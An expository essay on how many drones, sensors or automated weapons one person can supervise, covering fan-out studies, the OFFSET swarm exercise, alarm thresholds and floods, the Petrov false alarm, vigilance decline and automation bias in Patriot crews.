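Cummings, Bruni and colleagues (2007), in *Automation Architecture for Single Operator, Multiple UAV Command and Control*, compared simulator studies to see how automation changes the number of drones one person can supervise. People who had to both navigate a drone and operate its sensors managed one. With an autopilot, they managed two. When software proposed actions and waited for consent, people managed four or five. They managed eight to 12 only when software handled navigation or the mission with little or no need for approval.

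The highest number in the comparison came from Cummings and Guerlain, whose subjects handled up to 12 Tomahawk cruise missiles in flight. The missiles flew and navigated themselves, and the operators made only mission decisions. Cummings, Bruni and colleagues explain that a fast missile on a one-way trip has little time or fuel for a person to do much more than direct it to a goal. The figure of 12 therefore partly reflects how little work each missile required, and it is little evidence of how closely an operator could check each one.

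The maximum number of drones an operator can supervise may also be well above the number that gives the best results. In most of these studies, experts watched the operators and judged their performance acceptable. In another study, Cummings and colleagues assigned a cost to missed targets, delays and fuel. Their model predicted the best results with two to four drones per operator, and significantly worse performance beyond about five. More automation did not always help. In an experiment with up to four drones, people did better when they had to approve each action than when the software acted unless they objected.

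### One commander and a hundred robots

Much larger numbers come from OFFSET, a DARPA program to develop swarms of small drones and ground vehicles for use in cities. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the program's last field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and concluded that one person can supervise such a swarm.

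The commander wore a virtual reality headset inside a building and could not see the robots directly. The headset showed a model of the mock town outside, with the robots moving through it. The robots searched buildings for information, located a high-value target and tried to secure it. Coded tags on walls and boxes represented people, bombs and intelligence, and some tags could disable a robot that came too close. Sensors on the commander recorded heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. An algorithm used these readings to estimate overall workload every five seconds, on a scale where 60 or more counted as overload.

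Many of the hundred robots were simulated. On the main days of data collection, the team had between 81 and 93 physical vehicles and added between 30 and 125 simulated ones. Four of the 12 shifts with data took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles because it was raining. The interface handled both kinds identically, but only the simulated vehicles always carried out their orders, so replacing them with real ones would probably have given the commander more problems to sort out.

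Two commanders took turns. Both had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017, so their results are probably close to the best anyone could achieve with it. Other people changed batteries, watched for safety and revived disabled drones, and an experimenter relayed radio messages. The exercise therefore shows that one person could give all the commands when supported by a sizeable crew.

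### Was the workload "undue"?

Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* reports that one person can supervise more than 100 robots. A version of that article in Mobility Engineering Technology, *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100 Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles*, adds that doing so did not subject the person to "an undue workload". It quotes Adams as saying that workload estimates frequently crossed the overload threshold, "but just for a few minutes at a time". IEEE Spectrum reported that the commanders were overloaded only 3 percent of the time.

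The 3 percent figure is correct as an average, since Adams and colleagues classified 377 of 12,181 workload estimates as overload (3.1 percent). But the overload was unevenly spread across the 12 shifts. Four shifts had none, and a fifth had only five overload estimates. On 16 November, with official visitors watching, the team launched as many vehicles as it could and kept the pace high. Over those 35 minutes, 70 of 432 estimates (16 percent) were in overload, which amounts to nearly six minutes. After the visitors left, the share fell to 4.7 percent.

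The commander could often give orders to a large group quickly, but finding out what had happened to its vehicles was much harder. The highest workload estimate of the shift came when the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still blocked over the launch area, and whether the returning ones had finished their tasks or been disabled. The longest continuous overload lasted three minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was working out how many vehicles were still active and how many needed new batteries.

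These estimates could be wrong in either direction. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so Adams and colleagues estimated visual workload from an average in a model of a different task, although one commander considered vision the largest part of the work. The noise meter also failed in every shift. But stress probably raised the commander's heart rate and breathing on the day of the visit, making the physical workload look greater than it was. The commander's own workload ratings during the visit were lower than the algorithm's.

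Whether brief overloads count as "undue" workload depends on the job. In a search exercise, a blocked drone can hover or fly home until the commander gets to it, but someone supervising a weapon in automatic mode could miss several engagements in three and a half minutes. Workload estimates also don't show how often a commander overlooked a robot doing the wrong thing, which is what matters most if the robots are armed.

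### When the number changes

Drones run out of power, crash and join from other units, so an operator's workload can change abruptly during a mission. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested this with 34 people recruited online. Each person watched a series of seven-second clips of drones in four colours flying across a map. In each clip one drone disappeared, and the viewer had to name its colour and rate the mental workload from 1 to 7.

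For 16 of the participants, the swarm had between four and 20 drones and changed by at most two from one clip to the next. These small changes made little difference to accuracy. Compared with when the number stayed the same, people tended to report equal or higher workload after a small decrease, and equal or lower workload after a small increase. Hunt and colleagues attribute the first result to effort carried over from the larger swarm, and the second to the benefit of easing people into a larger one.

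The other 18 people saw between eight and 24 drones, and the number changed by larger amounts. They identified the missing drone less accurately after the number rose by eight or more than when it stayed the same, and slightly more accurately after it fell by eight or more. The leftover workload disappeared after these large changes, perhaps because people started afresh.

The study reports no significance tests, and the differences in workload were modest. People may also keep each rating close to their last one, which would produce the same pattern after small changes even if no effort carried over. That explanation fits the drop in accuracy after a large increase less well. The drop suggests that a supervisor should not receive a colleague's whole group of drones at once. Hunt and colleagues note that in practice software could do most of this kind of monitoring, leaving the operator to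 assign tasks and deal with new problems, neither of which their experiment tested.

### What raises the number, and what it hides

Fan-out assumes that each system needs its own attention. Crandall and Cummings (2007) state this assumption explicitly for their model in *Identifying Predictive Metrics for Supervisory Control of Multiple Robots*, where the robots perform independent tasks. One operator can command more systems if they take orders as a group. If a 20-second command directs ten drones instead of one, the operator with a fan-out of seven can command 70 drones in seven groups.

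This is largely how OFFSET reached its numbers. The commander could choose a tactic, such as surveying a building, and let the software pick suitable vehicles nearby. The software then displayed all the vehicles carrying out the same tactic as one group. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team's system, designed for a single operator commanding more than 150 vehicles. Comparing that number with the 12 Tomahawks would be misleading, because the operator is not attending to 150 separate things.

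The arrangement works as long as the drones in a group behave alike. If each of the 70 drones also needs 20 seconds of individual help once an hour, those exceptions take 1,400 seconds an hour, or 39 percent of the operator's time, but supervising the seven groups already takes all of it. A display that shows one symbol per group also makes it harder to see that one drone has gone after something else. Hunt and colleagues note that summary displays can reduce workload, but operators often still need to look at individual drones to diagnose faults.

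Planning software saves time by letting people make decisions before the mission. The OFFSET team wrote its plans in advance, tested them in simulation and divided them into phases, which the commander released one at a time. On the day of the visit, a single plan with eight tactics sent out dozens of vehicles within seconds. A commander who releases a phase approves many actions at once, based on what the planners expected to find. If civilians have since moved into a building, the plan still looks the same on the screen, so the commander has to remember which assumptions it depends on.

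Language models could shorten interactions further by letting the operator give orders in ordinary speech. "Search the north side again, but keep away from the school" is quicker to say than to draw on a map. The software must then determine where the north side begins and how far to stay from the school. If it replies only "understood", the operator can't tell whether its interpretation matches hers, and a misunderstanding could send the whole group to the wrong place. Showing the resulting routes and boundaries before the drones move would reveal many such errors, but checking them uses up some of the time saved by speaking.

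With each of these aids, the operator makes fewer, broader decisions. Fan-out rises because the operator spends less time interacting with each system, including less time looking at it.

### When many systems ask at once

The queue model assumes that requests are independent, but systems that share a radio network, a launch area or a software version often need help at the same time. Suppose 20 systems hardly ever need help, but one fault makes them all request it at once. If each request takes 12 seconds to handle, the average wait is 114 seconds and the last system waits 228. With 100 systems, the last one waits almost 20 minutes. The operator may have been idle for hours beforehand, so a low average workload doesn't rule out these delays.

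OFFSET had such surges at almost every large launch. Brown (2023), in *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm*, describes the difficulty of launching up to 250 vehicles from a small area, where GPS errors increased the space each one needed. Vehicles blocked one another, and those that were blocked could not carry out their tasks. Each tried to find a new path by itself, and the commander normally gave them time to do so. On the day of the visit, according to Adams and colleagues, the commander stepped in earlier to get the swarm moving, and the estimated workload rose above the threshold within the first five minutes.

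The next day the mobile network that linked the robots failed repeatedly for about an hour and a half. Each network restart also required restarting all the vehicles and the software that relayed their orders. Greater skill with individual robots would not have helped the commander.

A designer can reduce surges in requests by letting systems solve common problems themselves and by launching them in smaller batches. Letting the operator answer identical requests with one command also helps, but it is risky when requests that look the same have different causes. For example, 20 drones may report an unknown vehicle when 19 of them see the same truck and one sees an ambulance.

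### Sharing the work

A second operator can take on some of the workload. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had 48 people search simulated buildings for bombs, 16 alone and 32 in pairs. Some had six bomb-sniffing robots, while others also had eight minesweepers, which made the task considerably harder.

In the harder task, people in pairs reported 36 percent less mental activity and 27 percent less time pressure than people working alone. They also answered 42 percent more questions from a simulated commander, which suggests that they had attention to spare. But their minesweepers found only slightly more mines, an average of 30.5 per pair compared with 28 for one person alone. Whetten and colleagues think the task limited how many mines they found, since most lay near the doorways and the rest were hard to find. Pairs in which one person concentrated on the minesweepers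 tended to find more mines. The pairs also had a few extra minutes of practice, and nine of the 16 were married couples, who may coordinate better than two soldiers who have just met.

In the same researchers' simulation, two operators running five robots each outperformed one operator running ten, the most he could handle, even after the researchers took off 20 percent to account for communication. The two operators had time to spare, so they could attend to a robot before its performance fell to the minimum. A single operator also did best with about half of his capacity unused. The exact figure depends on the model's assumptions, such as performance that rises and falls linearly, but the queue model also supports leaving spare capacity. A second operator for the 20 systems in the earlier example would cut the average wait from 48 seconds to about two.

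Operators can also shorten waits without adding staff by sharing their systems. Suppose two operators have 20 systems each, with an average wait of 48 seconds. If both take requests from a common list of 40 systems, the wait falls to about 21 seconds, because neither sits idle while the other has a queue. But whoever takes a request must first find out what that system has been doing. If this adds one second to each request, the wait rises to 39 seconds. If it adds three seconds, both operators are busy all the time and the queue grows without limit. Sharing therefore works best when the systems are similar and the display quickly shows what each one is doing.

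In *Predictive Model for Workload in Remote Operators During sUAS Contingency Scenarios*, Chandarana, Shyr and Tyson (2023) write that many questions remain about how several operators would share a pool of drones. One of them is who has the final say over a given machine. In the bomb search, either member of a pair could command any robot, and a robot that received conflicting orders followed the most recent one. With armed drones, that rule would let one operator unknowingly cancel a stop order the other had just given.

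## How alerts from many sensors reach one person

Someone who supervises sensors rather than drones spends most of her time on false alarms. A border tower or buried vibration sensor raises an alert whenever its readings are unusual enough, and most unusual readings come from wind, animals or sensor faults. The number of false alarms that reach her depends largely on the alert threshold, which an engineer set long before her shift.

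### From threshold to screen

A sensor buried beside a fence, for example, measures ground vibration many times a second, and software condenses the measurements into one score a minute. The score is rarely zero, because wind and distant traffic also shake the ground. If the score exceeds a threshold, the software opens an alert and records the time and place. It may also turn a camera towards the spot. A central computer merges the alert with others from the same area, gives it a priority and adds it to a list on the operator's screen, usually with a sound. The operator looks at any picture and either dismisses the alert or sends someone.

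Detection theory, which engineers developed for radar in the mid-20th century, models a sensor's scores as two overlapping bell curves, one for minutes when nobody is there and another, at higher values, for minutes when someone walks past. Because the curves overlap, a gusty minute can score higher than one with a light-footed intruder, and no threshold separates the two kinds of minute perfectly.

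Suppose background scores average 0 and an intruder's scores average 4.5, both with a standard deviation of 1, and each intruder is in range only long enough for one score.

| Threshold | Intruders detected | False alarms from one sensor | False alarms from 200 sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 98% | 9 a day | one every 48 seconds |
| 3.2 | 90% | 1 a day | one every 7 minutes |
| 4.0 | 69% | 1 in 22 days | one every 2.6 hours |

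Lowering the threshold from 3.2 to 2.5 catches about three quarters of the intruders the sensor was missing but produces nine times as many false alarms. To improve both figures at once, the owner needs a better sensor, one that moves the two curves further apart.

The theory also gives the best threshold, provided someone can put a cost on each kind of error. It is the score at which

(chance of that score with an intruder) / (chance of that score without one) = *N* × (cost of a false alarm) / (cost of a miss),

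where *N* is the number of readings without an intruder for each reading with one. If 200 sensors see one intruder in ten days, *N* is about 2.9 million. A threshold of 3.2 is then right if missing an intruder costs about 40,000 times as much as a false alarm. Few organisations write such a ratio down, but they commit themselves to one whenever they set a threshold. The calculation also assumes that every false alarm costs the same, which is doubtful if the operator has stopped looking carefully by the hundredth.

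### One alert in 2,000

Let *d* be the chance of detecting a real event, *r* the number of real events a day, and *a* the number of false alarms a day from the whole network. Each day the network raises *dr* real alerts and *a* false ones on average, so

share of alerts that are real = *dr* / (*dr* + *a*).

With 200 sensors and one false alarm a day from each, *a* is 200. With one intrusion in ten days, *r* is 0.1. Even if the sensors detect every intruder, the share of alerts that are real is 0.1/200.1, or about one in 2,000. With 90 percent detection, it is about one in 2,200. Better detection therefore hardly changes the share, while halving the false alarms roughly doubles it. Real alerts make up such a small share mainly because intruders are rare, much as the rarity of enemy missiles made Patriot's few launches in 2003 so likely to be mistakes.

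A manufacturer could truthfully advertise this sensor as right 99.9 percent of the time, because it gives a false alarm in only one minute out of 1,440.

If each alert takes 30 seconds to check, the operator is busy only 7 percent of the time, which would count as a light workload in a queue model. But working one eight-hour shift a day, she would see a real alert only about once a month.

### When two sensors must agree

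The owner can cut the false alarms by requiring a second sensor to confirm each alert. Suppose he rearranges the 200 sensors into 100 pairs, with both sensors in a pair watching the same spot, and intruders still cross the watched ground once in ten days. The pairs cover fewer places, but he can now choose how to combine the alerts within each pair.

| Rule for raising an alert | Intruders detected | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
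|---|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 99% | 200 a day | 1 in 2,000 |
| Both in the same minute | 81% | 1 in two weeks | just over half |
| Both, with the threshold lowered to 2.5 | 95% | 5.6 a day | 1 in 59 |
| Both, but 5% of false alarms have a shared cause | 81% | 5 a day | 1 in 64 |

Two independent sensors rarely give a false alarm in the same minute, so requiring both to detect an intruder before alerting removes nearly all false alarms. It also raises the share of intruders missed from 10 percent to 19 percent, because a miss by either sensor now prevents an alert. Lowering both thresholds from 3.2 to 2.5 lets the pairs detect more intruders than single sensors did at 3.2, with about one thirty-sixth as many false alarms.

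The last row shows the effect of another common-cause failure, in which the sensors share a weakness. For example, a deer shakes the ground and also shows up as a warm shape on a thermal camera. If only 5 percent of each sensor's false alarms come from such causes, the pairs produce about 70 times as many false alarms as they would if their errors were independent.

If both sensors miss the same intruders, as they might in fog, requiring them to agree loses fewer detections than the table suggests, but accepting either sensor's alert adds few. Requiring agreement also helps a deliberate intruder, who then needs to defeat only one sensor.

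### Crying wolf and trusting silence

When one alert in 2,000 is real, an operator who ignores an alert is nearly always right, and people learn this. After false alarms, they respond to later alarms less often or more slowly, which the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz named the cry-wolf effect in 1984. The effect appears in laboratory experiments even when a much larger share of the alarms is real than in the sensor network. When half the alarms or fewer are valid, most people leave a considerable share of them unanswered. They ignore far fewer if they can look at the data behind an alarm, although the benefit depends on what else they have to do at the time. A camera picture beside each alert should therefore help, but checking it takes attention from other work. Guards protecting a real site may also behave differently from laboratory volunteers.

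Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes two kinds of trust in an alarm system, compliance and reliance. An operator complies when she acts on an alarm, and relies on the system when she takes its silence to mean that nothing is wrong. An earlier experiment, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), suggested this distinction and also found that people used the information from warnings less well than they could have, whether or not the warnings were valid.

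In the network of single sensors, silence is much more trustworthy than an alarm. With 90 percent detection, an intruder gets through unnoticed about once in 100 days, or in about one silent hour in 2,400. Lowering the alarm threshold reduces misses, which should make people rely more on silence, but it also adds false alarms, which should make them respond less to alarms. Experiments suggest that false alarms also affect how far people rely on silence, so an engineer who lowers the threshold to make silence more trustworthy may make the operator trust the whole system less.

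When one sensor raises an alarm and the others detect nothing, people may be able to tell that the alarm is false. In 1979 an American warning centre received a false indication of a Soviet missile attack, and officers dismissed it because none of the warning satellites showed a launch. The Center for Arms Control, Energy and Environmental Studies in Moscow, which describes the incident, considers such reassurance the satellites' most important function so far. More false warnings followed in June 1980. The suspected cause was a 46-cent chip, but engineers could not make it fail again in tests. According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call*, Defense Secretary Harold Brown warned President Carter that an unrelated fault might someday produce another false alert, but argued that people reading the sensor data would prevent any irreversible action. Checking an alarm against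 other sensors works only if those sensors would already have detected a real attack.

### Alarm limits in process plants

Refineries and power stations have long had the same difficulty, and they publish figures that military operators rarely disclose. The main guide is EEMUA 191, *Alarm Systems*, which a British association of engineering equipment users first issued in 1999 and which reached its fourth edition in 2024. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the goal in the original guidelines was less than one alarm per operator every ten minutes in normal running, while two was considered manageable and five probably excessive. In the first ten minutes after a plant upset, fewer than ten alarms is manageable and more than 20 is hard to cope with.

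According to the control-system maker Emerson, the American standard ISA-18.2 and the international standard IEC 62682 set the same long-term maximum as EEMUA 191, 12 alarms an hour. Emerson says these targets are based largely on the practical experience of companies that sat on the drafting committees. They are therefore closer to informed custom than to a measured limit of human attention. According to the trade magazine Chemical Engineering, an operator may manage ten alarms in ten minutes only for short periods, and only if the alarms are simple.

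Many plants have run far above these levels. The Energy Institute (2011), a professional body for the energy industry, compared EEMUA's recommended average of 144 alarms a day with 1,200 in oil and gas, 1,500 in petrochemicals and 2,000 in power generation. At peak times, power plants reached 350 alarms in ten minutes. Chemical Processing describes a study of 37 operator consoles that found a lower average of 2.3 alarms every ten minutes, so the recommended rates are within reach.

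The example network of 200 sensors raises 1.4 alerts every ten minutes, which EEMUA would call manageable. But the limits are meant for alarms that need a response. IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, uses a definition from the standards in which an alarm indicates a problem requiring the operator's action. A sensor network can stay within the recommended rate while almost none of its alerts meet that definition, so its owner should also set a target for the share of alerts that are real.

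### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

On 24 July 1994 an explosion and fires damaged the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. A lightning storm that morning had disrupted the plant. A control valve was shut while the control system showed it as open, and liquid built up for hours with no way out.

The two operators received 275 alarms in the last 11 minutes before the explosion, about one every two and a half seconds. One person spending 12 seconds on each would have needed 55 minutes. The standards now call this an alarm flood. Under IChemE's definition, a flood begins when more than about ten alarms arrive in ten minutes and ends when the rate falls below five in ten minutes.

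The alarm priorities were little help to the operators because the refinery had classed 87 percent of its alarms as high priority. EEMUA recommends classing about 5 percent of alarms as high priority and 15 percent as medium, according to the control-system maker ABB. If the 275 alarms followed the refinery's overall proportions, about 240 were high priority, compared with about 14 under EEMUA's proportions.

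*The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a summary by Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, attributes the accident partly to the alarms, but also to screens that gave no overview of the process and to attempts to keep the unit running when it should have shut down. An overview might have shown the operators that liquid was entering one part of the plant and not leaving it, which they could not easily have worked out from even a shorter list of alarms.

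### Fewer alerts on the screen

Engineers reduce the number of alerts mainly by grouping related ones, ranking the rest by priority, and suppressing those they expect to be useless. Each method can hide an alert that matters.

Grouping combines many alerts from one event into a single item, so a storm that shakes 40 fence sensors appears as one line on the screen. Some systems also mark the first alarm, since it may be nearest to the cause. Grouping by place and time can hide a second event that happens during the first. If someone climbs the fence during the storm, his alert may join the storm group, and an operator who dismisses the group will dismiss his alert with it. A group should therefore reopen when one of its sensors shows a different pattern, for example when a vibration moves steadily along the fence.

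Engineers commonly rank alerts by the severity of the consequences and the time available to respond, according to a bulletin on alarm management from NIH (2022), the American medical research agency. A serious alert with two minutes left ranks above an equally serious one with an hour left. In a sensor network, though, the severity depends on how the software classifies what it detects. If it labels a crawling man as an animal, his alert goes to the bottom of the list, and on a busy night the operator may never reach it. Gradually raising the priority of old low-priority alerts would get more of them checked, but the operator would also have to check some alerts caused by real animals.

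Suppression removes alerts altogether. Its mildest forms deal with readings that hover around the threshold. A deadband keeps an alert that starts at 3.2 active until the score falls below, say, 2.8, so a score wavering between 3.1 and 3.3 produces one alert instead of dozens. A timer can require the vibration to last several seconds, but this also misses anyone who crosses quickly.

Stronger ways to reduce alarms depend on what the system is supposed to be doing. NIH describes alarms that change with the state of the equipment, and flood suppression, which temporarily removes alarms that engineers expect. Instrumentation Tools' *Alarm System Management*, a forum post for control engineers, also lists shelving, in which an operator silences an alarm for a while. If software on a guarded fence suppressed alerts along a patrol's route, an intruder following the patrol would raise none. An operator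 might also shelve a faulty sensor's alarm and go off duty without telling her replacement.

Suppose a filter in the network of single sensors removes 95 percent of the false alerts and 5 percent of the real ones. The operator then receives about ten alerts a day instead of 200, and about one in 118 is real. I would accept that exchange for most fences, since she is much more likely to look properly at ten pictures than at 200. But nobody will see or learn from the real alerts that the filter removes unless the system keeps a record of removed alerts and someone regularly checks a sample.

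### Five launches from Montana

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a siren went off in a bunker south of Moscow where Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty. A Soviet satellite had reported a missile launch from the United States, and reports of four more followed. Petrov recalled in the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* that the computer rated the warning's reliability as "highest" and changed its message from a launch to a missile strike. He reported the warning as a false alarm.

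Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite viewed the American missile fields at a grazing angle. This should have made missile exhaust easier to detect, because the atmosphere absorbs much of the sunlight reflected along such a path. But that night the sun, the satellite and Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana were in line, and high clouds probably reflected sunlight straight into the satellite's infrared sensor. Different clouds caught the light in turn, which would explain the five reported launches. The computer treated the additional reports as a reason for greater alarm, although they probably had the same cause and so added little evidence.

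Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. He expected an American attack to involve hundreds of missiles, according to Korducki's *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (2025). He also knew the system unusually well. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) reports that he spent most of his time refining its software, and that the Soviet military had put the system into service before it was fully ready. He was also suspicious because the warning had passed 28 or 29 levels of checks, and he doubted that a real launch would do so under those conditions.

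No other sensor had confirmed the launches, and Physics Today points out that the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual. This was only limited evidence of a false alarm, because the radars could detect warheads only after they rose above the horizon. That left about 15 minutes of warning, while the satellites were meant to give about 30. *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001), a reprint of the earlier article with added remarks by Petrov, says he decided in less than five minutes. At that point the radars would probably have shown nothing even in a real attack, and waiting for radar confirmation would have used up about half of the warning time. Petrov told the BBC 30 years later that he had never been sure and put the odds at 50-50.

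Sources disagree about how much depended on Petrov. The BBC says retaliation would have been almost certain if he had reported an attack, and Petrov believed that nobody would have contradicted him. Podvig told Korducki that the alert went automatically to higher command centres, and that Soviet leaders would not have launched without evidence of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Podvig's account seems more convincing because it explains the procedure above Petrov's level. On that account, Petrov gave his superiors a reason to disbelieve an alert they already had, rather than overriding it.

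The following year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite in a different orbit as a backup, so that reflected sunlight could not blind both satellites at once. Podvig (2002), in *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System*, still judged the system capable of detecting a massive attack but unreliable for individual launches. This assessment supports Petrov's reluctance to believe a report of five missiles.

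## Why people watching automation miss its errors

Stanislav Petrov doubted his computer in 1983 partly because he knew it so well. Most supervisors know their machines much less well and find them right nearly every time they check.

Psychologists have identified several ways that people watching automation miss its errors. Their attention declines over a long watch. They overlook things that rarely appear. They are slow to take over a task that a machine has been doing, and they often accept its output without the checks they would otherwise make. All of these can affect the same crew at the same time, but they have different causes, so a measure that helps with one may do nothing for another.

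### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines that their equipment could detect. In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth began to study why, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement*, a review of the research that followed. In his best-known experiment, the Clock Test, people spent two hours watching a pointer move around a dial in regular steps and reported its occasional double jumps. Detection fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour and then declined more slowly.

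People become worse at noticing rare events the longer they watch for them. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement, and many laboratories have reproduced it. *The Human Side of Automation*, a report for the US Army (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), puts the limit of effective watching at about half an hour when little happens on the display, even for highly motivated operators. Patriot crews on deployment typically work for 12 to 24 hours at a time (Drzymala, Graves and colleagues, 2019, *Enhancing Training of Supervisory Control Skills for Automated Systems*). Designers sometimes have operators write a log to keep them alert, but people can fill in a log without thinking about what the entries mean.

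Laboratory watches are also much busier than real ones. *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the subject, reproduces curves from three laboratories, each with about 30 signals an hour. In the 2003 war, all the Patriot batteries together engaged nine missiles in a month. No experiment can use targets that rare, because each subject would produce almost no data. How much vigilance declines in a real missile battery is unknown, although fewer signals probably make the decline worse.

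An operator's detection rate can also fall for two reasons, as *Beyond detection rate* points out. She may be getting worse at telling targets from the background, or she may need more evidence before she reports one. Her false alarm rate helps distinguish the two. Suppose she starts by detecting 84 percent of targets, with false alarms on 2.3 percent of the occasions when there is no target, and later detects only 69 percent of targets. If her false alarm rate has fallen to 0.6 percent, she can tell targets from the background as well as before but has raised her threshold for reporting them. If it is still 2.3 percent, her ability to tell them apart has declined. Rest might restore that ability, while an operator who has stopped expecting targets needs a reason to expect them again.

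### Things that hardly ever appear

People often miss rare targets even when they are not tired. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed people cluttered pictures of overlapping, semi-transparent objects and asked whether each contained a target, such as a tool. People missed a much larger share of the targets when few pictures contained one, and the researchers called the results "disturbingly inaccurate". The task resembles searching luggage for knives or X-rays for tumours.

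*Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (Fleck and Mitroff, 2007) offers a less worrying explanation, which is that people often see the rare target but respond too fast. After answering "no" hundreds of times, they get into a quick rhythm and may press "no" again just as they notice the target. When participants could correct their last answer, they caught many of these mistakes.

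Later evidence suggests that a chance to correct mistakes would not be enough for extremely rare targets. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a game in which players looked for illegal items in luggage. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 illegal items each appeared in less than 0.15 percent of searches, and players spotted these only 27 percent of the time. For items that appeared in more than 1 percent of searches, the rate was 92 percent. The players had nothing at stake, and some of the rare items may have been hard to recognise because players had seldom seen them, but a supervisor has the same difficulty with an error she has never seen.

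How often each particular item appeared mattered in the game, so a busy screen doesn't necessarily protect against this problem. A Patriot crew may handle hundreds of tracks in a shift but go a whole career without seeing the computer label a friendly aircraft as a missile.

### Taking over from the machine

An operator who notices an error still has to work out what is happening. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in 1995 using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that gives advice based on stored rules. When the program failed, people who had relied on it heavily understood the situation less well and took longer to decide than people who had been doing the task themselves. The effect was smaller for people who had kept more control. Endsley and Kiris thought the main cause was the change from actively working out an answer to passively receiving one.

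In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked Army researchers how crews could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, one of the researchers he asked, interprets the panic as the crew's scramble to rebuild their understanding of the air battle before they can decide whether to intervene.

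The loss of the US Navy F/A-18 in 2003 shows how much can go wrong when operators have to act in a hurry. By then, Patriot batteries were keeping their launchers on standby. When a ballistic missile track appeared, the officer directing several batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. He only wanted them to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. Hawley thinks the officer either didn't know the mode or forgot it under pressure. Radar interference had created the false track, and the Patriot missile's seeker found the F/A-18 while searching for a ballistic missile. An Army board wanted to reprimand the officer for failing to stop the missile in flight, but Hawley considered this a judgment made in hindsight.

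Lisanne Bainbridge gave the classic explanation for this kind of failure in *Ironies of Automation* in 1983. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the parts they can't work out how to automate, which are often the hardest. They also ask people to watch for mistakes by a machine that was chosen because it does the job better than people do. Automation also takes away the routine work that helps operators learn and keep their skills. Operators therefore have to take over when something unusual has happened, with less practice than if they had been controlling the system by hand.

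A more reliable machine may therefore require more training, because it gives its operators fewer chances to practise on the job. Hawley, Mares and Giammanco (2006), in *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems*, add that beginners have trouble learning on an automated system at all, because it may handle all the simple situations by itself. On manual equipment, they can start with those and progress to complex ones. Hawley et al. asked whether crews should first learn on less automated equipment, but left the question to experiments.

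### Accepting the machine's answer

People can also follow the machine when they are alert, well practised and looking straight at evidence of an error, a tendency called automation bias. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divides the resulting mistakes into two kinds. Errors of omission occur when someone fails to act because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission occur when someone follows a wrong instruction or label, as when a crew fires at a friendly aircraft marked as a missile.

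Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the experiments in 2010. They found automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals, so adding a second operator doesn't necessarily remove it. They also concluded that neither training nor instructions could prevent it. A related problem, checking the machine too rarely, appeared mostly when other tasks competed for people's attention.

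Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested automation bias in a military scenario with a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries. Respondents had to identify aircraft, and some received advice from an AI system. People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the advice. Those who knew a little were most inclined to follow it too readily, and this tendency levelled off among people who knew a great deal. The respondents were members of the public who faced no real threat, so the experiment is better evidence of how trust varies with knowledge than of how often a trained crew would make the mistake. The results suggest that a short introduction to a system could be worse than none.

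Accepting the machine's answer is often reasonable. Suppose that letting a missile through and shooting down a friendly aircraft are equally bad. If 99 of every 100 proposed launches are correct, the crew should hold fire only when the evidence is at least 99 times more likely if the machine's label is wrong than if it is right. In 2003, nine of the 11 Patriot engagements by American units were correct, so a ratio of 4.5 would have been enough to justify holding fire.

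A crew that overestimates the machine can therefore reason soundly and still make a terrible decision. If an odd flight path is ten times as likely when the label is wrong as when it is right, a crew that believes the machine is right 99 percent of the time will put the chance of a mistake at about 9 percent and fire. A crew that relied on the 2003 record would put it at 69 percent. Eleven engagements are too few to give a precise figure, but crews told to trust the system completely would have had no reason to hold fire, whatever the evidence.

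### How Patriot crews learned to trust the system

According to Hawley, after the 1991 Gulf War the Army put less experienced people in its Patriot crews, shortened their training and expected them to trust the system without question. The Army board that investigated the 2003 losses criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement. It considered Patriot "too lethal" for crews trained to such a limited standard.

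Rote drills suit work with a fixed order of steps, such as setting up equipment. They are less suited to an air battle, where the right action depends on what the crew can infer from incomplete evidence. Hawley and colleagues note that a trainee could pass every task in sequence and still have no idea how to fight the battle as a whole.

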